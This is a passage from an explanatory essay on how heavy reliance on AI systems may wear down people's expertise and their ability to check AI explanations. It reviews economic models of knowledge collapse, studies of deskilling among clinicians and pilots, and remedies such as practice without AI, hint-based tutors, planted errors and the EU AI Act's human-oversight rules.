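The direction of that effect is an input to the model. If AI helps people turn reasoning into knowledge, both abilities can rise. A tipping point appears only when AI greatly weakens one of the links between the abilities. If it weakens only the link from reasoning to knowledge, a tipping point requires a maximum effect at least 1.23 times the strength of that link. At its maximum, such an effect would reverse the link, so people who reasoned more would end up knowing less. Other settings produce a 31-year cycle in which reasoning scores swing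 between about 9 and 43, on a scale where 100 is average. Jolakoski and colleagues present the cycle only as a structural possibility, and it seems to be no more than that.

The researchers know of no study that has followed people's abilities over several years of sustained AI use, so they based the human part of their model on an illustrative path of ageing between 20 and 60 and varied the effects of AI instead of estimating them. Another limitation is that the model is about general intelligence, which people could keep while losing the subject knowledge they need to check an explanation.

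### When a whole community stops learning

People may also know less because those around them have stopped finding things out. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, three researchers at MIT, model this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In their account, a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who work something out for themselves gain both, and some of the general knowledge reaches others. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug may post the solution online, where it helps strangers.

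AI agents advise people on their particular cases, and knowledge of those cases is what people have a private reason to work for. Each person can sensibly make less effort and still decide better today. But each then adds a little less to what everyone knows, and nobody takes that loss into account.

Let K measure how accurately a community understands its field. In a simplified notation, the model's equation is

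1/K(next) = 1/(K + E) + V

where E is the general knowledge that people's effort adds and V is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. Suppose that K is 5, E is 5 and V is 0.1. Then 1/10 + 0.1 is 0.2, so K stays at 5. If AI leads people to halve their effort and E falls to 2.5, K sinks to about 3.9 and stops there, as skill does in the invented model when reliance is fixed.

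But effort isn't fixed, because knowledge of a particular case is worth less to someone who doesn't understand the field. As K falls, effort brings less reward, so people make less of it, and K falls further. The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage change in effort for each 1% change in its reward. The tipping point is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

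The figure of 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain K with the effort people choose when K is already close to zero. The effort needed is proportional to K², and the effort chosen is proportional to K raised to half the elasticity. If K drops to a hundredth of its value, the effort needed drops to a ten-thousandth. With an elasticity of 2, the effort chosen drops only to a hundredth, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, it drops to a millionth, and K keeps falling to zero.

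Above an elasticity of 4, a community that starts with enough knowledge can keep it as long as AI advice stays below a certain accuracy. Past that accuracy, knowledge collapses whatever level it started at. Below an elasticity of 4, more accurate advice still lowers the long-run level of knowledge, but without a sudden collapse. According to the MIT Stone Center, the authors' institute, recovering from a collapse would take a temporary halt to AI agents until knowledge had risen back above the tipping point, and then a permanent cap on their accuracy.

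Acemoglu and colleagues don't fit the model to data or estimate the elasticity in any field. As motivation, they cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI. They also cite declines in reading and writing on Wikipedia in areas that ChatGPT covers well. Both are signs that people contribute less to shared knowledge, but neither shows whether the response is strong enough to cause a collapse. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes summaries for often leaving out the condition on elasticity.

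The most important assumption may be that AI doesn't add to general knowledge. In the basic model, only people produce general knowledge, and case-specific advice is worthless without it. That is why extremely accurate AI advice does so much harm in this model, while a sufficiently accurate system does none in the invented one. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some general knowledge without human effort, general knowledge stops falling before it reaches zero. OpenAI's mathematical results suggest that AI can now add a good deal of general knowledge in at least one field, though mathematicians still have to check and absorb the results.

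The models also differ on whether AI advice becomes less reliable as human knowledge declines. In *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence*, it does, because the AI systems draw on that knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues hold the accuracy of AI advice fixed in their basic equations. In the population version of Krakauer's model, the tool never fails once everyone depends on it, which keeps them dependent. Dependence is much less dangerous when the tool never fails than when it is getting worse.

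In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the Acemoglu model is alike and lives for one period. She argues that real communities include older specialists who maintain and pass on knowledge for its own sake, for their reputation or for their apprentices, so AI advice doesn't remove their reason to work. She compares them to the grandmothers who, according to some anthropologists, helped human children survive.

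Her objection is sound but limited. In the example above, if only specialists kept contributing, at 2% of the original effort (0.1 instead of 5), K would settle at about 0.95, nearly a fifth of its old level, instead of zero. That might or might not be enough to make learning worthwhile again for other people, and the specialists would need replacing when they retired.

### The cost of staying alert

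Employers could break the loop by paying people to keep checking, but the pay needed rises sharply as AI improves and errors become rarer, because a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to look. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose research is described in a partly AI-generated Knowledge at Wharton article, call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking an answer at $1, and checking always catches any error. Her employer can't see whether she checked and pays a bonus whenever the final answer is right. If the AI system is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises her chance of the bonus from 90% to 100%, so the bonus must be at least $10 for checking to be worthwhile. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, checking adds only one percentage point, and the bonus must be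 at least $100.

The employer pays this bonus on every answer, so preventing one error costs $100 with the worse system and $10,000 with the better one. An employer who could see whether the reviewer had checked would need to pay only $1 an answer, so most of the expense comes from being unable to tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational employer might respond by limiting the use of advanced AI, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. If the employer accepted failures, reviewers would lose the practice they get from checking, so their skill would probably fade as well.

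The working paper behind the Tuck School of Business podcast combines this incentive problem with the loss of skill. Robert Shumsky, who wrote it with Taylor and James Siderius, explains that workers stay engaged when AI is predictably bad and can safely disengage when it is perfect. The danger is in between, when AI is usually right, workers are tempted to pass its output along, and the firm bears most of the cost of the mistakes. In that range, a better AI system can lower the firm's profits because it has to spend more to keep workers attentive.

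The three researchers assume that people forget complex tasks faster than simple ones. For complex tasks, firms in their model often end up with either non-experts who lean on AI or experts who stay fully engaged, with little in between. This split resembles the two stable levels in the invented model, but here it results from the employer's choices. The researchers also find that making a skill easier to relearn can make people less careful, because they expect to catch up later. The research by Bastani and Cachon and the Tuck paper are both based on assumptions about incentives, but some professionals check carefully without extra pay.

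### Losses that nobody notices

People who notice a skill slipping can decide to practise, but the accountants who had relied on software for a decade didn't notice. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) may describe an early stage of the same process among cancer specialists. The study followed the first year of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans at a North American hospital group. It involved 42 doctors, physicists, planners and administrators, and included 24 interviews and 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked.

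With the system, planning took 15% less time, the plans improved, and staff said they felt more confident. After a few months, however, some began to say things like "My intuition is rusting", and one specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly. Ehsan and colleagues call such effects asymptomatic because they did not show up in the hospital's performance figures.

The researchers conclude that manual skills had atrophied, but they base this on what people said and did in the sessions and did not check it against a test of unaided planning. The specialists had noticed something and asked for help, so the loss was apparent to some staff even though it did not show up in the hospital's measurements.

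Performance figures can easily miss a loss like this. In the invented model, a reader whose skill has fallen from 0.89 to 0.18 lets through 16 errors per 1,000 explanations with the 2% system, up from 11 with the older one. Even if every error drew a complaint, complaints would rise by only five per 1,000 explanations, and she would be finishing her work much faster.

If people hand over more work because they feel less able to do it, those who don't notice that they have lost skill avoid one cause of further loss. But they also miss the warning that might have made them practise, and the greater danger for them is that they keep approving work they can no longer judge.

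### Experts who train no successors

A field can lose knowledge if its experts retire before anyone has learned what they know. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide (2025) in which firms automate entry-level tasks, so novices lose the contact with experts through which they learn what nobody has written down. An individual firm has a reason to automate these tasks, because a newcomer it pays to train may leave for a competitor.

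In the invented model, a newcomer starts with no skill. Because her skill is below 0.5, she hands over 90% of her tasks, and her skill never rises above 0.18. A colleague who trained before the AI system arrived uses it under the same rule but stays at 0.89. Krakauer also concludes from his model that the order matters, and argues that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before AI coding agents. This conclusion depends on newcomers being free to hand over that much work. A trainee whose supervisor makes her work unaided would get past the 0.5 threshold.

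Suppose careers last 40 years, people of all ages are evenly represented, and every newcomer gets stuck at a skill level of 0.18. The profession's average skill falls from 0.89 to 0.71 after 10 years and 0.54 after 20, although no individual has become worse. The quality of the work may fall more slowly than average skill, because firms can send the difficult cases to the remaining experts.

After that the loss becomes harder to reverse. A person who has lost a skill can practise it again with colleagues who correct her, but once a profession's last experts have gone, nobody is left to correct anyone. If newcomers then learned at a tenth of the normal rate, even one who did 80% of the work herself would level off at 0.44, below the threshold. Textbooks, recordings and AI tutors would make up for some of this, and the tutoring experiments suggest that they could make up for a good deal, but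 how much of an expert's judgement they can pass on is unknown. MIT Sloan quotes an expert who thinks that knowledge gained through years of practice is at risk, especially among younger workers, but that is a prediction, not a measurement.

### What slows the loop

Visible failures make people rely on AI less, as Anthis and colleagues showed in an experiment with error-prone diagrams. This effect weakens as systems improve and as their users become less able to see the failures. Suppose someone reads 20 AI explanations a week. If she can spot 89% of errors and the system is wrong 10% of the time, she notices nearly two errors a week. If she can spot 18% of errors and the system is wrong 1% of the time, she notices about one every six months. She would still notice obvious failures, such as a program that crashes.

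As skilled checkers become scarce, employers who need them will pay more, which should also help by giving more people a reason to train. In the Tuck model, firms have a strong incentive to maintain expertise where mistakes are costly, as in health care. The market responds slowly, though, because a specialist doctor takes a decade or more to train. It also works only if employers know they need better checkers and can recognise them, which is difficult if they have lost the knowledge too.

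Acemoglu and colleagues point out that medicine requires a minimum number of years of training, whatever the reward for learning. This makes the effort people put into learning less responsive to incentives and a collapse of knowledge less likely. In a survey of American health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Their worry doesn't prove that they have lost skills, and it may lead some of them to keep practising.

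Loss of knowledge is therefore most likely to feed on itself where people can hand nearly all of a task to AI, rarely see their mistakes and are not required to train. The loop has less effect on people reading about a field they never knew. A tenant who asks an AI system about her deposit has little legal skill to lose, but she depends on other people still having that skill.

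## Ways to keep the ability to judge

Employers, developers and lawmakers can try to make each of the argument's premises less true. They can have people practise without AI, build AI systems that teach while they help, push people to check explanations, or make explanations easier to check. Each remedy takes time or money, and researchers have tested few of them for longer than a single session.

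### Practice without AI

The most direct remedy is to have people do some of their work without AI. In the invented model, someone who hands over 90% of her tasks to AI ends up with a skill of 0.18. If she worked without AI one day in five, she would hand over 72% overall and her skill would settle at 0.44. If she did so two days in five, her skill would pass 0.5 in about a year and a half. Above that level she chooses to do most of the work herself, so her employer could drop the schedule.

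Airline pilots already have rules like this. To fly for an airline in the United States, a pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, which can be done in a simulator. Regular simulator training must include flying arrivals and departures by hand and coping with unreliable airspeed readings. Since 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration has also encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow, but it does not require this.

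The best evidence that recent practice matters comes from comparing pilots who get different amounts of it. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. The researchers did not assign extra practice, so the comparison can't show how much a practice schedule would help.

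Practice also has to include the thinking needed to check a computer's work. A rule about take-offs and landings does little for the skill that the pilots in Casner's simulator had most trouble with, working out where they were without the flight computer. Similarly, an accountant could fill in routine reports by hand every Friday and still be unprepared for the unusual client whose report the software gets wrong.

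The Polish endoscopists had something like a schedule of unaided work, because their AI system was available only on some days, but their detection rate without it still fell. If that decline was real, occasional unaided work did not prevent it, perhaps because the doctors did not pay full attention during it.

Employers lose output when staff practise working without AI. If an accountant works twice as fast with AI, a five-day week with one AI-free day produces 10% less than a week without one. A competitor who skips the practice has lower costs until something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations that use AI agents to adopt processes that preserve their overseers' skill in the field, and to rotate staff to protect their attention. Testing this proposal would take months or years.

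### Help that leaves the work to the learner

An AI system that left the thinking to its user would reduce the need for separate practice. Bastani and colleagues tested a tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and students who used it did no worse on the exam than students who had only books. But withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and learners can get the answers from another chatbot.

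Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to make people ask an AI for answers less often while keeping the answers available. They had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. Most practised with an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

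The researchers tested two interventions, separately and together. The first was feedback after every problem, written by a language model given the record of the person's requests. The feedback described how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. It did not tell them how much help to ask for next time. The second was a points system. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

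| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Test questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the full answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). It also raised the odds of getting a test question right by about 50% (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). People with feedback got about 65.5% of the test questions right, compared with 60% for people who had the assistant without feedback, or one more correct answer for every three people.

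These results are encouraging but fragile. Maier and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, so they tested only for effects in the predicted direction (p = 0.026 and 0.030). Testing for effects in both directions would have put both p-values just above the usual 0.05 threshold. People given feedback also reached only about the level of those who never had AI. The group with the assistant alone had not clearly fallen below that level, so there was little harm for feedback to undo.

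It is also unclear how the feedback worked. Across all the groups with AI, people's odds of getting a test question right were 32% lower for each additional 10% of practice problems on which they asked for the full answer. Feedback reduced the share of problems on which people asked by about 5 percentage points. Even if asking for answers caused all of that difference in scores, this reduction would explain only about half of the gain from feedback. The rest may be luck, or the feedback may have made people pay more attention to the correct solutions. It did not make them noticeably better at predicting their scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If people asked for fewer answers only because a message kept prompting them, they might go back to their old habits without it.

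The points made people use the assistant less, but did not clearly reduce requests for full answers. People who could earn points had, if anything, lower test scores. They reported more mental effort than people given feedback, but learned no more. An employer who charged staff for using AI might get a similar result.

The assistant gave full answers only when asked, and this default may have mattered more than either intervention. Fewer than 40% of people with only the assistant ever asked it for a full answer, whereas 61% of the AI users in one of Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments mostly asked for answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask outright discouraged people, but they can't confirm this because none of their groups had an assistant that gave answers without being asked.

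People who were less confident that they could do fractions without AI asked for full answers more often, as expected from the fourth premise. Feedback showed no sign of helping them more or less than it helped others.

Maier and colleagues suggest that general-purpose assistants could give feedback like this by default, but it would require an extra call to a language model and take users time to read. Developers may be reluctant to interrupt people who only want an answer, and a tax adviser in a hurry would probably turn it off. The experiment tested people immediately after one session, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts a week.

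### Answering before the AI does

Other designs try to get people to check the AI's answers. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own view, so a system can require users to answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design in *To Trust or to Think*, along with others that made people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. In their experiment, 199 people chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations. They liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

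A reader can accept fewer wrong answers without judging any better. Suppose an AI system gets 80 answers in 100 right, and a reader rejects 10% of its answers at random. She catches 2 of the 20 errors and rejects 8 right answers. If a new design makes her reject 30% at random, she catches 6 errors, so her overreliance falls. But she also rejects 24 right answers, and her correct verdicts drop from 74 to 62.

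Later research suggests this is a real problem. Zhu and colleagues summarise earlier experiments as showing that designs of this type reduce overreliance without making people better at choosing when to rely on AI. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions on their own, then see a language model's advice and answer again. Three interventions added to the advice, such as a warning that it might be wrong, also reduced overreliance but generally didn't help people rely on the model at the right times.

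Answering first might still preserve knowledge by making people practise, but the one direct test did not support this. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, ran three experiments on nutrition choices. People who chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation made better decisions but learned nothing measurable. People learned only when they saw an explanation with no recommendation and had to reach the decision themselves. This fits the Turkish and American experiments, in which people learned the part of the work they did. People may put little effort into a first answer when they know a better one is coming.

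Most of the burden falls on the user, because answering first takes up much of the time that AI saves. It also requires some prior knowledge, and the tenant who has never read a deposit rule could only guess. All three studies were short, so they don't show whether users would still give serious first answers after a month.

### Planting errors

Airports have long used software to keep baggage screeners alert. It inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Real weapons are so rare that a screener might otherwise go for months without finding one.

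People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short spells of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding them when targets became rare again. However, rarity had mostly made people less willing to report a target, not less able to see one, so practice with planted targets may also lead to more false alarms. A false alarm hardly matters when a screener only has to open a bag, but it matters more when a reviewer rejects a correct diagnosis.

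Planted errors could also reduce what an employer must pay to get answers checked. In the earlier invented example, checking an answer cost the reviewer $1, and she needed a $100 bonus for every right answer to make that worthwhile. Suppose her employer now plants an error in one answer out of ten and pays her $10 for each one she catches. Checking then earns her an average of $1 per answer, which is enough. For every 100 answers, the employer spends $100, and the 90 answers without planted errors contain 0.9 real errors on average. Each real error caught therefore costs about $111 instead of $10,000. The employer would also have to penalise false alarms, or she could collect every bonus by rejecting everything.

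Planting errors also measures whether people can still check the AI's work. The accounting firm in Rinta-Kahila's study learned that its staff had lost their skill only after it stopped using the software. A few planted errors a month might have exposed the decline while the software was still in use. If reviewers are told what they missed, they also get the experience with mistakes that people seem to lose when AI does the work.

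Somebody has to write planted errors that resemble real ones and remove them before they reach a client. AI can help write them. Irons and colleagues had a language model produce "plausible but incorrect" answers, which one researcher checked and lightly edited. But a model may not produce on request the errors it makes unintentionally, which are the ones reviewers most need to practise on. Staff may also resent the tests or stop trusting a good system.

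Airports have planted threats for more than 20 years, so this remedy has a longer record of use than any other here except pilots' practice. But airport use is not a controlled trial, and most researchers who have planted errors in AI output measured how many errors people caught, not whether people improved.

### Explanations that are easier to check

Developers could reduce the expertise needed to check an explanation instead of trying to maintain readers' expertise. Zhu and colleagues tested ways to rewrite a language model's explanation without changing its answer. The method that worked on maths had a language model compare the explanation with several other answers to the same question, then rewrite it to mark the points of disagreement as uncertain. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones.

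The table shows how much three of these methods changed the verifiability score, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover explanations from three small models.

| Rewriting method | School maths | Competition maths | Academic questions | Questions that invite misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainer language | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | 0 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
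| Comparison with other answers | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Claims checked by a stronger model | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Plainer language made explanations of school maths harder to judge, perhaps because it removed steps where a reader could have spotted a mistake. Comparing answers helped with maths, mainly when the answer was wrong. It did not reliably help with factual questions, and for one model it made results noticeably worse on questions that invite misconceptions. Zhu and colleagues think that a model can't find a false claim by comparison if it lacks the information to check the claim. Comparison also has the same weakness as agreement between experts. If the model repeats a common myth every time, its answers will agree, and the rewritten explanation will contain no warning.

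The raters in these tests were AI models, so the gains for human readers are unknown. The tests also did not measure how readers' skills change over time. Marks that show where to look could keep people checking, or could lead them to check only what is marked. Each rewritten explanation also takes several runs of a model, and the developer or the user must pay for them.

A simpler way is to show readers the source. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw three paragraphs from the article caught about twice as many errors as people who saw an AI explanation, but took about eight seconds longer over each correct judgement. Over 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, they would spend 13 more minutes and catch 12 more errors. If only one answer in 100 were wrong and people caught errors at the same rates, they would spend the same 13 minutes and catch less than half an error more on average.

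Irons and colleagues suggest that software does less damage when it gathers information than when it also recommends a decision. People given paragraphs from an article still had to decide for themselves, and they found the task less taxing than people who had to search the whole article. But people with the whole article did best on answers that summarised or listed several things, although their lead over those with paragraphs could be due to chance.

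Like explanations, passages can leave out information readers need to judge an answer. The software chose the paragraphs whose words best matched the AI's answer. If an answer about a tenant's deposit left out the exception for tenants who leave no forwarding address, a search based on that answer might not find the paragraph that contains it. Readers would still need the full source, or some idea of what to search for. The experiment took people 17 minutes on average, and the researchers warn that professionals who know their sources well might behave differently.

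### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them during use can understand their limits, interpret their output, watch for automation bias, and override or stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

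The requirements of Article 14 do not yet apply, so nobody can yet say whether they improve oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

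Article 4 originally required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough of what the Act calls AI literacy. The same amendment weakened this duty. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), companies must still take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. An earlier draft, published by the Council of the EU, would have gone further and passed the task to governments, partly because of the burden on smaller companies.

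More AI literacy would not necessarily help people check explanations, because it is knowledge about AI rather than about the subject being explained. The Act's definition, reprinted in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A lawyer who learns that language models invent court cases has a good reason to check their output, but may still be unable to tell that a contract lacks an important clause.

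Neither article requires proof that an overseer can still do the task. The article on assigning oversight comes closest because it requires competence, but it doesn't require an initial or repeat test. An employer could appoint an experienced radiologist in 2028 and never check whether she could still read a scan unaided in 2038. Aviation rules are stricter because they require pilots to have recent practice as well as a qualification.

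Lawmakers could similarly require people who oversee AI to pass a test without AI every year or two. Employers would pay for the time, and each profession would have to set tests that resembled the work. Examiners would need the skill themselves, so the rule would be easier to introduce while plenty of people still had it.

Such a rule would not cover most people who read AI explanations. The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and requiring a licence to ask about a deposit would be strange. The tenant's protection depends on whether the developer designs her chatbot to show her the deposit rule itself and prompt her to look for exceptions.
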